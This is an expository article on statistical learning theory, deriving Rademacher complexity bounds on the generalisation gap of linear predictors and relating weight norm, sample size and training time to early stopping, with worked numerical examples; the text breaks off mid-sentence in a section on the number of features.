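# Rademacher complexity bounds for linear predictors, and why training past an early-stopping point widens the generalisation gap

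## What is the generalisation gap, and why does it need a bound?

A linear predictor scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. Gradient descent, the usual way of choosing the weights, fits them to a set of training examples. The fitted predictor usually does better on those examples than on new ones from the same source, and the difference is the generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of predicting from samples, provides upper bounds on this gap. One family of bounds uses a quantity called Rademacher complexity. For linear predictors, these bounds grow with the length of the weight vector and shrink with the square root of the number of examples. Since the weight vector generally gets longer as gradient descent runs, the bounds also connect the gap to training time and to the old practice of stopping early.

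### The learning problem

A training set holds n examples, each pairing an input x, which is a list of numbers, with a label y, which is a real number in regression and either +1 or −1 in classification. The standard assumption is that all n examples are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution, and that new examples will come from it too. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, illustrate this with repeated uniform draws from the population of eligible voters, but add that real samples seldom fit this description, since some people never answer and populations change. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Its accuracy may change drastically, and a bound that assumes a single distribution does not cover that change.

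A linear predictor has a weight vector w and gives the input x the score w·x, the inner product of the two. In regression the score is the prediction. In classification its sign is the prediction, and its size is a rough measure of confidence. A loss function turns a score and a label into a penalty, and two of them matter most for linear predictors:

- squared loss, for regression: ½(w·x − y)²
- logistic loss, for classification: ln(1 + exp(−y w·x))

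The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative. Logistic loss is close to zero, but never exactly zero, when the score is large and has the right sign. When the sign is wrong, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the score's magnitude.

The training loss of w is its average loss over the n training examples. The expected loss is its average loss over new examples from the same distribution. Anyone with the data can compute the training loss, but nobody can compute the expected loss, because that would require the distribution. The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss, which gives an identity that Hardt and Recht call a tautology and still think worth keeping in mind:

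expected loss = training loss + generalisation gap

Optimisation takes care of the first term on the right, which leaves the second, the generalisation gap. Hardt and Recht note that the gap is also called "generalization error" and "excess risk", though other writers use "generalization error" for the expected loss itself. Excess loss is better kept for the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor under comparison can reach. A predictor that does equally badly on training data and new data has no gap, but its excess loss can be large.

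Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly moves w a small distance in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. With step size η, one step on the squared loss is

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

and one step on the logistic loss is

w ← w + η · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ / (1 + exp(yᵢ w·xᵢ)).

In both cases the update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with the largest coefficients on the inputs whose labels the current weights predict badly. If the step size η is small enough, the training loss falls with every step until it can fall no further. The training time t is the step size times the number of steps. It is a more useful measure of training progress than the step count alone, because halving the step size and doubling the number of steps gives nearly the same weights.

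At t = 0 the weights are w = 0, which do not depend on the data, and every score is zero. Under logistic loss, every example, whether in the training set or new, therefore has a loss of exactly ln 2, or about 0.69, and the gap is zero. After a single step the weights depend on the training data, so the gap can become nonzero.

### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose someone chooses a weight vector before collecting n independent examples. Because the choice did not depend on these examples, the predictor's loss on each one has mean equal to its expected loss on a new example. The training loss is the average of these n independent losses, so it equals the expected loss on average, and typically differs from it by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n.

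Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, makes this precise. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

expected loss − training loss ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.12 for 100 examples and 0.012 for 10,000. It does not depend on the input dimension. If losses range up to c instead of 1, it is multiplied by c. Squared and logistic loss are unbounded, so the result applies to them only if the scores (and, for squared loss, the labels) are bounded. The bound shrinks faster with n for a fixed classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. Hardt and Recht show that, with the same confidence, its error rate on new data is at most ln(1/δ)/n, which is 0.03 for 100 examples.

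### Weights chosen after seeing the data

The same inequality does not apply to the trained weights, and a small example shows how large the error can be if we use it anyway.

If the labels of 100 training examples are fair coin flips, unrelated to the inputs, every predictor has an expected error of 50% on new examples. We then draw 1,000 classifiers at random, whose predictions on the training examples are in effect independent coin flips. (Linear predictors with random weights behave this way if the training inputs are at right angles to one another.) Each classifier will get about 50 of the 100 labels wrong, give or take 5, and has about a one in 1,100 chance of getting 34 or fewer wrong. Among 1,000 classifiers, it is more likely than not that at least one does so. A classifier that gets 34 wrong has a training error of 34%, an expected error of 50% and a gap of 0.16. Hoeffding's inequality,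 wrongly applied to the classifier with the lowest training error, would put its gap below 0.12 with 95% confidence, but the gap exceeds 0.12 in more than 99% of repetitions.

The gap comes from selecting among the classifiers, not from a fault in any one of them. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye and be chosen.

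Gradient descent finds a predictor that fits the training data far more effectively than a search through random guesses. If the labels are still coin flips and the training inputs are orthogonal and of equal length, one step on the logistic loss from w = 0 gives weights that are a positive multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ. The score of training example j is then a positive multiple of yⱼ, because the other terms vanish, so the predictor classifies every training example correctly. Its expected error is still 50%, so one step has produced a gap of 0.5 in the error rate.

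Hardt and Recht describe an intermediate case, overfitting by ensembling. They draw k random classifiers, discard those that do no better than chance on the sample, and let the rest vote. Each remaining classifier has a slight advantage on the sample by luck, and the vote adds these advantages up. With constant probability the gap is at least of order √(k/n), whereas picking the single best of k gives only about √(ln k / n). Combining many predictors that each fit the sample slightly by chance therefore overfits much faster as k grows than choosing the best one. Gradient descent also computes a kind of combination, a sum over training examples.

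The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why applying Hoeffding's inequality to a single predictor does not bound the generalisation gap of a trained one. Each predictor has a set of unlucky samples, on which its training loss is misleadingly low. The inequality limits the probability of that set to δ, but it does not identify the samples in it, and the set differs between predictors. Training looks for a predictor that fits the sample, so it tends to favour predictors for which that sample is unlucky. The inequality even allows every sample to be unlucky for the predictor trained on it.

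A stronger requirement, uniform convergence, solves this problem. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the training loss and the expected loss are close for every predictor in a set at once. The unlucky samples, where this fails for at least one predictor, have total probability at most δ. On any other sample, all weights in the set have a small gap, however the training procedure arrived at them.

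This is easy to arrange for a finite set. If the bound fails for each of M predictors with probability at most δ/M, the chance that it fails for any of them is at most δ, and ln(1/δ) in the formula above becomes ln(M/δ). For the 1,000 random classifiers, the permitted gap rises from 0.12 to 0.22, which is well above the typical winner's 0.16. The logarithm grows slowly with M, but a large enough set can still make the bound useless. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date, with 2n students, n observations, and all 2²ⁿ possible rules to choose from. Some rule fits the observations perfectly, but its predictions are no better than guesses for the students not observed, who make up at least half of the total, so its expected error is at least a quarter. The bound still holds, but it permits a gap of more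 than 0.8.

This kind of counting works even less well for linear predictors, because there are infinitely many weight vectors. But many of them are nearly alike and do well by chance on nearly the same samples. A sensible measure would ignore their number and capture how well the set as a whole can fit random labels, which is roughly what Rademacher complexity does. With unlimited weights and many features, linear predictors may fit random labels perfectly, as in the one-step example. The set therefore needs a limit, and the natural one is on the weight norm.

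Testing on held-out examples gives a numerical estimate of the expected loss that is hard to beat. The weights are trained without those examples, so they can be treated as fixed in advance, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. However, the test uses data that could have gone into training, and it does not explain why the predictor generalises. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, it amounts to saying that the predictor does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. A bound in terms of the weight norm and the sample size is usually much looser, but it relates the gap to two quantities one can change.

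### Early stopping and the usual picture

Early stopping means ending gradient descent before the training loss reaches its minimum. In practice, people set aside part of the training data as a validation set. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the common recipe of stopping when the validation error begins to rise and keeping the weights that had the lowest validation error. A final estimate of the expected loss needs a third data set, because the validation set has already been used to select the stopping point.

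Early stopping is motivated by a picture in which the training loss falls throughout training, while the expected loss is U-shaped, falling at first and then rising. The usual explanation is that gradient descent learns the strong, real patterns first, because they reduce the training loss most, and fits chance patterns in the training sample later. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), which studies linear regression on randomly generated features, splits the expected loss into a bias that decreases with training time and a variance that increases. When the labels are very noisy, the increase in variance soon outweighs the decrease in bias, so training has to stop early.

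Expected loss often follows a U-shaped curve over training time, but not always. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) analyses gradient descent for predictors that are linear in a transformed input, and finds a sharp threshold in the geometry of the transformation. The expected loss is lowest at a finite time on one side of the threshold, and on the other side it is lowest at the end of training, when the predictor fits even the noisy labels exactly. Textbooks also contain an older U-shaped curve, which plots expected loss against model complexity instead of training time. Hardt and Recht think this curve bears little resemblance to what practitioners observe, since the expected loss often keeps falling as models grow well past the size needed to fit the training data exactly.

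### Bound, gap and expected loss

The expected loss, the gap, and the upper bound on the gap are easy to confuse, but they need not move in the same direction. The invented numbers below are consistent with one another and with a bound that holds at every moment.

| Training time | Training loss | Expected loss | Gap | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
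| 10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Between times 1 and 10 the gap quadruples, but the predictor still gets much better on new data because the training loss falls by more than the gap grows. The expected loss rises only when the gap grows by more than the training loss falls, as it does between times 10 and 100. From 100 to 1,000 the gap stays constant while its upper bound keeps rising, so a rising bound doesn't necessarily mean that the gap is widening.

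This matters when someone uses a bound to decide when to stop training. Adding the training loss to the bound on the gap gives an upper limit on the expected loss. In the table, that limit is lowest at time 1, but the expected loss is lowest at time 10. In *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) propose a rule of this type for linear regression. They add the average absolute training error to a term proportional to the weight norm divided by √n, observe that the error falls while the norm term rises, and estimate the first time at which the sum stops decreasing. Because the distribution is unknown, they minimise an upper bound on the expected loss instead of the expected loss itself. Their derivation shows that the bound is U-shaped, but not that the expected loss reaches its minimum at the same time, so they check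 this against held-out data.

In practice, bounds and gaps sometimes behave differently, at least for deep networks. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports that many bounds based on weight norms fail to reflect even the improvement in generalisation that comes with more training data. It also notes that continuing to train a network after it makes no errors on the training set can improve its performance on new data. Linear predictors are far simpler, so one can often calculate all three quantities and compare them.

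## What is Rademacher complexity, and how does it bound the gap?

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of predictors can fit random labels. To compute it, we give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, find the predictor in the set that best matches the signs, and average the quality of this match over all patterns of signs. These random signs are called Rademacher variables, after the mathematician Hans Rademacher.

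### Definition

Let F be a set of functions that each assign a number, such as a score or a loss, to an example. Take a fixed sample S of n examples z₁, …, zₙ and give each an independent random sign σᵢ. The empirical Rademacher complexity of F on S is

Rad_S(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

E_σ is the average over all 2ⁿ sign patterns. The supremum, sup, is the largest value that functions in F reach or come arbitrarily close to, and a different function may do so for each pattern. The population Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(F), is the average of Rad_S(F) over samples of size n from the distribution. We can in principle compute the empirical version, Rad_S(F), from the data, but the population version depends on the unknown distribution.

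If F contains a single function, its complexity is 0, because the function can't be chosen to match the signs and each sign averages to zero. If the functions in F take the values ±1 and can produce every pattern of them on the sample, the complexity is 1, because some function always matches the signs exactly. The 1,000 random classifiers from the coin-flip example lie in between. The best of them typically gets 66 of 100 random labels right and 34 wrong, so its correlation with the labels, and hence the complexity, is about 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. For linear scores with unlimited weights, the complexity is infinite except on degenerate samples, because scaling up the weights scales up any positive correlation with the signs.

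Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, describes the signed sum as roughly the correlation between a function's values and random noise. If some function in the set fits the noise well, minimising the training loss over that set is likely to overfit. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, interpret the sum by splitting the sample at random into two halves and subtracting a predictor's average loss on one half from its average loss on the other. Each example's loss has a plus or a minus sign in this difference, depending on which half the example is in, so the difference is a signed sum of the kind in the definition. It also resembles the gap, with one half serving as the training data and the other as new data.

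Probability theorists used such sums long before learning theorists did. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning*, credit Koltchinskii with proposing to compute the quantity from data and use it as a penalty on rich sets of predictors. Two papers from 2002 are the usual references for the resulting bounds. Koltchinskii and Panchenko, in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, applied the idea to classifiers built from many simpler ones. Bartlett and Mendelson, in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved a bound for general losses and gave rules for deriving the complexity of a large set from that of simpler ones.

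Definitions differ slightly between papers. Both 2002 papers take the absolute value of the sum, and Bartlett and Mendelson also multiply it by 2. The absolute value makes no difference if F is symmetric, meaning that it contains −f whenever it contains f. The set of linear scores with a limit on the weight norm is symmetric, since w and −w have the same norm, but sets of losses usually are not. With the absolute value, a set containing only the constant function 1 has a complexity of about 0.8/√n instead of 0.

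### Concentration of the worst gap

To bound the gap, we apply the definition to losses. Each weight vector w in the permitted set assigns to an example z = (x, y) the loss ℓ_w(z) of its score w·x on the label y. Let L be the set of these loss functions, and suppose that all their values lie in an interval of length c. The worst gap on a sample S is

Φ(S) = sup over w of (expected loss of w − training loss of w on S).

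Whatever weights the training procedure picks from the set, their gap is at most Φ(S).

Replacing one training example with another changes the training loss of each w by at most c/n and leaves its expected loss alone. No gap changes by more than c/n, so the worst gap does not either. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of n independent quantities that changes by a limited amount when one of them changes. Here it implies that Φ(S) exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/c²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

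Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ(S)] + c √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The last term is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for one predictor fixed in advance, and it does not depend on how many predictors the set contains. The bound therefore accounts for choosing the weights after seeing the data entirely through E[Φ(S)], the average worst gap. This average is zero for a single predictor and about 0.16 for the 1,000 random classifiers.

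### Symmetrisation

The average worst gap still involves the unknown expected losses. Symmetrisation removes them with an imaginary second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ) from the same distribution, often called a ghost sample. The expected loss of w equals its average loss on S′, averaged over all possible S′. It follows that

E[Φ(S)] ≤ E [ sup over w of (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓ_w(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_w(zᵢ)) ].

The right-hand side is at least as large because the best w can be chosen separately for each second sample S′, whereas on the left a single w has to maximise the difference averaged over all of them.

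Because zᵢ and z′ᵢ come independently from the same distribution, exchanging them does not affect the average. The exchange does flip the sign of the i-th term, so we can multiply every term by a random sign σᵢ and the right-hand side keeps its value. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, which separates the two samples:

E[Φ(S)] ≤ E [ sup over w of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ_w(z′ᵢ) ] + E [ sup over w of (1/n) Σᵢ (−σᵢ) ℓ_w(zᵢ) ].

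Both terms equal Rad_n(L), since −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ. The average worst gap is therefore at most 2 Rad_n(L), with one Rad_n(L) from each of the two samples.

An extreme case shows that the factor of 2 is sometimes necessary and sometimes larger than necessary. Suppose the set contains all possible classifiers, each error counts as a loss of 1, and inputs never repeat. For any sign pattern, some classifier makes errors exactly on the examples with a plus sign, which are half of the sample on average. The complexity of the losses is therefore ½, and the bound on the average worst gap is 1. If a fixed rule determines the label of every input, some classifier gets all the training examples right and every other input wrong, so the worst gap is 1. If the labels are coin flips, every classifier has an expected error of ½, so the worst gap is ½.

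### Contraction: from losses to scores

Scores are easier to handle than losses, because the score w·x is linear in the weights. The contraction lemma passes from one to the other. If the loss changes by at most G per unit change of the score, and F is the set of score functions, then on every sample

Rad_S(L) ≤ G · Rad_S(F).

Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, traces a version of the lemma to a book by Ledoux and Talagrand and credits Meir and Zhang with a simple proof. The proof given by Bandeira and colleagues replaces the losses with scores one example at a time. Fix the signs of all examples except the i-th, and let A(w) be the sum of their signed losses for the weights w. The average over the two values of σᵢ is then

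½ · sup over w and v of [ A(w) + A(v) + ℓ(w·xᵢ) − ℓ(v·xᵢ) ],

where w is the weight vector used when σᵢ = +1 and v the one used when σᵢ = −1, and ℓ is the loss on the label yᵢ. The difference between the two losses is at most G · |w·xᵢ − v·xᵢ|. Exchanging w and v leaves A(w) + A(v) as it was, so we can name them such that w has the higher score and drop the absolute value. What remains is the same expression with G times the score in place of the loss. Repeating the step for every example replaces all the losses.

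Logistic loss has G = 1, because its slope is between −1 and 0. For squared loss with the factor ½, G is the largest difference between a score and a label, so it is finite only if scores and labels are bounded. The number of errors has no finite G, because it jumps when a score crosses zero. But we don't need the lemma for classifiers with outputs ±1. The error on an example is (1 − y f(x))/2, and multiplying a random sign by y gives another random sign, so the complexity of the errors is exactly half that of the classifiers.

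For the 1,000 random classifiers, this gives a bound of 2 × ½ × 0.32 = 0.32 on the average worst gap, twice the true value. Adding 0.12 for 95% confidence raises the bound to 0.44, compared with 0.22 from counting the classifiers. Counting works better for a modest number of unrelated predictors, but the Rademacher bound stays finite for the set of all weight vectors within a norm limit, where the counting bound is infinite.

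*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) explains why textbooks state symmetrisation for the population complexity but contraction for the empirical one. Symmetrisation averages over samples, while contraction holds on each sample. Averaging the contraction inequality over samples gives Rad_n(L) ≤ G · Rad_n(F), which is the form needed here.

### The resulting bound

Combining the three steps gives the general theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every w in the set satisfies

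expected loss − training loss ≤ 2G · Rad_n(F) + c √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

This is the population version, whose first term depends on the unknown distribution. For a version computable from data, note that replacing one example also changes Rad_S(L) by at most c/n. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality then shows that Rad_n(L) is unlikely to exceed Rad_S(L) by much. If each of the two uses fails with probability at most δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every w in the set satisfies

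expected loss − training loss ≤ 2G · Rad_S(F) + 3c √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The constant 3 is the sum of 1 from the worst gap and 2 from the complexity, which the bound multiplies by 2. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) states both versions for functions with values between 0 and 1.

Suppose the loss is logistic, all scores lie between −2 and 2, and their complexity is 0.02 in both versions. The losses then span an interval of length exactly 2. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the first version bounds the gap by about 0.04 + 0.024 = 0.064, and the second by about 0.04 + 0.081 = 0.12. With 100 examples, the second version's confidence term alone would be 0.81, which is more than a predictor's loss before any training (ln 2, or about 0.69).

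Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and a single draw of the signs are enough to estimate the complexity. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the estimate is within 0.03 of the population value with 95% probability. Computing the estimate can be difficult, however, because it requires finding the supremum. For classifiers, this means finding the one with the fewest errors on random labels, a kind of optimisation that Bartlett and Mendelson call hard for interesting sets. Linear scores with a norm limit avoid this problem because their supremum has a simple formula, and their complexity is at most BR/√n.

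The bound requires the set of predictors to be fixed before the data arrive, so a norm limit read off the trained weights does not qualify without a further correction. The worst gap must also be a proper random variable, which is not guaranteed for a supremum over infinitely many functions. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and the population version of the bound, with the gap in absolute value, in the proof-checking language Lean. It handles infinite sets by reducing the supremum to one over a countable subset, which is possible when the functions vary continuously with their parameters, as linear scores do.

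### The converse

Complexity also bounds the average worst gap from below. For a symmetric set F of functions with values between −1 and 1, Awasthi and colleagues quote the two-sided result

½ (Rad_n(F) − 1/√n) ≤ E [ sup over f in F of |mean of f − sample average of f| ] ≤ 2 Rad_n(F).

If the complexity is 0.3 with 10,000 examples, for instance, the average worst difference is between 0.145 and 0.6.

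The lower bound comes from applying symmetrisation in reverse, an argument that Koltchinskii attributes to Giné and Zinn. The argument works for functions whose mean has been subtracted, and subtracting the mean changes the complexity by at most 1/√n. A set of two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, shows that the lower bound needs some such correction. The set's complexity is about 0.8/√n, because one of the two functions always matches the majority of the random signs. But the sample average of a constant equals its mean, so the worst difference between the two is zero.

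Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give a similar result for functions with values between 0 and 1, so it applies to sets of bounded losses. It needs no symmetry, provided the definition of complexity includes the absolute value. They conclude that the worst gap tends to zero as the sample grows if and only if the complexity does. By concentration, the worst gap is also close to its average on almost every large sample, so a high complexity of the losses means that some predictor in the set has a large gap, positive or negative. A high complexity of the scores doesn't guarantee such a gap, because contraction gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the losses. Logistic loss, for example, is nearly flat where scores are large and correct, so the scores can vary a great deal there while the losses hardly change.

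### The worst predictor and the trained one

Training doesn't necessarily find the predictor with the worst gap. Among all classifiers, the worst one is right on the training examples and wrong everywhere else. A classifier that is right everywhere has the same training loss, so the loss doesn't favour the worst one, but the bound is the same whichever one training returns.

The complexity of the scores does not depend on the labels either, so for given inputs it is the same whether the labels follow a simple rule or are coin flips. Since the theorem also holds for coin flips, the bound has to be large for any set of weights that can fit them, even if the actual labels are simple and the trained predictor has almost no gap. Bandeira and colleagues make a related point about large neural networks, where the worst-case complexity of the whole set is often so high that the bound is uninformative.

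Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call the worst gap a "crude upper bound" on the trained predictor's gap, but they also show that this bound can be hard to improve. In classification with no further assumptions, any method that picks a classifier from the set has, for some distribution, an excess loss of about the same order as the worst gap. But under the stronger assumption that a suitably simple set contains a predictor with zero squared loss, minimising the training loss gives an expected loss that can shrink almost as fast as 1/n. The complexity of the losses generally shrinks no faster than 1/√n, so with many examples the bound is far above the trained predictor's actual gap. Localised versions of the complexity, which count only predictors with low loss, reduce this difference.

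### What improved on the VC dimension

Before these bounds, the standard measure of complexity for classifiers was the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. It bounds the gap in the error rate by a term of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. This bound holds for every distribution, but Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) note that such distribution-free measures typically give conservative estimates. Koltchinskii and Panchenko add that the VC dimension can be very large or infinite in important examples, such as neural networks.

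Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that occur. If examples have 1,000 features but all the inputs lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, linear classifiers without an intercept can label at most ten of these inputs in every possible way, although their VC dimension is 1,000. The empirical complexity reflects the ten dimensions automatically. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that their bounds are never much worse than those based on the VC dimension and can be considerably better. The two kinds of bound are of nearly the same order for the least favourable distribution, so the improvement comes from easier distributions.

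Rademacher complexity also applies to real-valued scores and losses, which matters more for a bound that involves training time. Doubling a weight vector changes none of its classifications, so the VC dimension of linear classifiers is the same with or without a limit on the weight norm. However, doubling every weight vector in the set doubles the scores and their Rademacher complexity.

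## How does the bound for linear predictors depend on weight norm and sample size?

If the weight norm is at most B and every input has length at most R, the Rademacher complexity of linear scores on n examples is at most BR/√n, which does not include the number of features. For a loss that changes by at most G per unit change of the score, the general theorem bounds the generalisation gap by 2GBR/√n plus a confidence term. Doubling B doubles the complexity bound, and bringing it back to its original value takes four times as many examples.

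### Derivation

Let F_B be the set of score functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B. The score is linear in w, so the signed sum of scores is the inner product of w with a signed sum of inputs, u = Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ:

Rad_S(F_B) = (1/n) E_σ [ sup over ‖w‖ ≤ B of w·u ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·u is at most ‖w‖‖u‖, and hence at most B‖u‖. The weight vector of length B that points in the direction of u reaches this value, so the supremum is exactly B‖u‖ and

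Rad_S(F_B) = (B/n) E_σ‖u‖.

This formula lets us estimate the complexity without searching over predictors. We draw random signs, add up the signed inputs and measure the length of the sum.

The average length is still awkward to calculate by hand, but the average squared length is simple. Jensen's inequality, applied to the square root, connects the two: E‖u‖ ≤ √(E‖u‖²). Expanding the square gives

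‖u‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢσⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ).

When i and j differ, flipping σᵢ turns each sign pattern into another equally likely one and reverses the sign of the term, so these cross terms average to zero. When i = j, the product σᵢσⱼ is 1 and the term is ‖xᵢ‖². Only the squared lengths remain:

Rad_S(F_B) ≤ (B/n) √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ BR/√n.

The vector u is the end point of a random walk with n steps, each of length at most R. The steps partly cancel, so the walk typically ends within about R√n of its start, although it could get as far as nR. Dividing by n gives R/√n.

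Sutherland (2024) gives this proof in the university course notes *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory* and points out the middle expression, which uses the actual input lengths instead of the largest one. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 inputs have length 1 and the other 100 have length 10. Then R = 10 and the simpler bound is 0.1B. The root-mean-square length is only 1.41, so the sharper bound is 0.014B, about seven times smaller.

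Sonoda and colleagues include the bound BR/√n in their 2025 Lean formalisation, so a computer has checked every step of the proof. They use the same argument, including the sign flip that removes the cross terms.

### Two inputs, and a lower bound

With B = R = 1 and just two inputs of length 1, we can compute the complexity exactly.

If the inputs are orthogonal, u is the diagonal of a unit square for every choice of signs, so its length is always √2 and the complexity is √2/2 ≈ 0.707. This equals the upper bound BR/√n because Jensen's inequality is an equality when the length is constant.

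If the inputs are identical, u has length 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so its average length is 1 and the complexity is 0.5. A linear predictor gives identical inputs the same score, so it cannot match opposite signs, but its scores for orthogonal inputs can be set separately. For an angle θ of at most 90° between the inputs, the complexity is (cos(θ/2) + sin(θ/2))/2, which is already 0.68 at 60°.

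The value 0.5 is as low as the complexity can go here. Awasthi and colleagues prove that on every sample

Rad_S(F_B) ≥ (B/(√2 n)) √(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²),

which is BR/√(2n) if all inputs have length R. Their proof uses Khintchine's inequality: for any fixed numbers aᵢ, the average of |Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ| is at least 1/√2 times √(Σᵢ aᵢ²). They apply it to each feature separately and then combine the features into a vector.

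The sum of the inputs' squared lengths therefore determines the complexity to within a factor of √2, and the angles between the inputs can change it only within that factor. For large n, n identical inputs of length R have a complexity of about 0.80 BR/√n, while n orthogonal inputs of the same length have a complexity of exactly BR/√n. Orthogonality requires at least n features, so the number of features can affect the complexity for inputs of a given length, but never by more than about 41%.

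Even when the bound on the complexity is nearly exact, the bound on the gap may be loose. We can compare the gap with its bound in one simple case. Let the labels be fair coin flips, ±1, unrelated to the inputs, and let the loss be −y(w·x), which is low when the score w·x is large and has the right sign. Every w then has an expected loss of zero, so its gap is minus its training loss, or w·(1/n)Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The largest gap in the set is (B/n)‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖. Since the labels are themselves random signs, the average of this largest gap is Rad_n(F_B), half the theorem's bound of 2 Rad_n(F_B) for G = 1.

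In this example, the predictor with the lowest training loss also has the largest gap. Minimising the training loss within the norm limit therefore produces the worst-case gap, which is proportional to B and, for inputs of equal length, roughly proportional to 1/√n. The gap can be much smaller if the labels follow a simple rule.

### The full inequality in numbers

The confidence term in the general theorem contains c, the length of the interval in which the losses lie. For logistic loss, scores between −BR and BR give losses between ln(1 + exp(−BR)) and ln(1 + exp(BR)). Sutherland shows that the difference between these is exactly BR. With G = 1, the theorem becomes

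expected loss − training loss ≤ 2BR/√n + BR √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w of norm at most B. The bound BR/√n on the complexity holds on every sample, so it also holds for the average over samples. We can therefore use the population version of the theorem, which has the smaller confidence term.

Let B = 5, R = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The norm term is 2 × 5/100 = 0.10, and the confidence term is 5 × 0.0122, or about 0.06. Both are proportional to BR/√n, so they change together:

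| Norm limit B | Examples n | Norm term | Confidence term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap passes 0.69, the logistic loss of w = 0, when B is about 21. For larger B, the bound cannot guarantee that a trained predictor has a lower expected loss than w = 0, even if the predictor's training loss is zero.

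The same quantities also bound the excess loss. If w minimises the training loss among all weight vectors of norm at most B, Sutherland shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss exceeds the lowest in that set by at most (BR/√n)(2 + √(2 ln(2/δ))). This bound is 0.24 for the values in the first row of the table. A larger B raises the bound but also admits more predictors, so the lowest expected loss in the set may fall.

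The bound depends more strongly on B for squared loss, because G grows with the scores. If labels lie between −1 and 1, G is BR + 1. For B = 5, R = 1 and n = 10,000, the norm term 2GBR/√n is 0.60, and doubling B raises it to 2.20. Once the scores can be much larger than the labels, doubling B nearly quadruples the bound.

The sharper form of the complexity bound reduces the norm term but doesn't reduce the confidence term. In the sample where 1% of the inputs have length 10, with B = 5 and logistic loss, the simple form gives a norm term of 1.0 and a confidence term of 0.61, or 1.61 in total. If we know that the root-mean-square length over the whole distribution is 1.41, the norm term falls to 0.14. The confidence term stays at 0.61 because the range of the loss depends on the longest possible input. If we know the root-mean-square length only from the sample, we need the version of the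 theorem whose confidence term has a factor of 3. That term is then 2.04, which is larger than the entire simple bound.

### The number of features

An older method covers the infinite set of predictors with finitely many small balls. We apply Hoeffding's inequality to the centres and use the fact that nearby weight vectors have similar losses. In d dimensions, covering all weight vectors of norm at most B takes at most (3B/η)^d balls of radius η. The logarithm of this number is proportional to d, so the resulting bound grows roughly like √d.

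Sutherland computes both bounds for logistic loss. With B = 5, R = 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the covering bound is about 0.33 for 10 features and 2.9 for 1,000. The Rademacher bound is 0.16 in both cases, and would be the same for infinitely many features. The covering bound has an extra factor of √(ln n), which more refined covering arguments can remove.

The number of features often still affects the bound through R. If each of the d features is +1 or −1, every input has length √d and the complexity bound is B√(d/n). Adding features leaves the bound unchanged only if neither the inputs nor the permitted weights get longer. Rescaling the inputs doesn't lower the bound, because halving them halves R but the weights must double to give the same scores, so BR stays the same.

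Gaussian inputs have no largest length, so R is infinite. Averaging the sharper form over samples still gives

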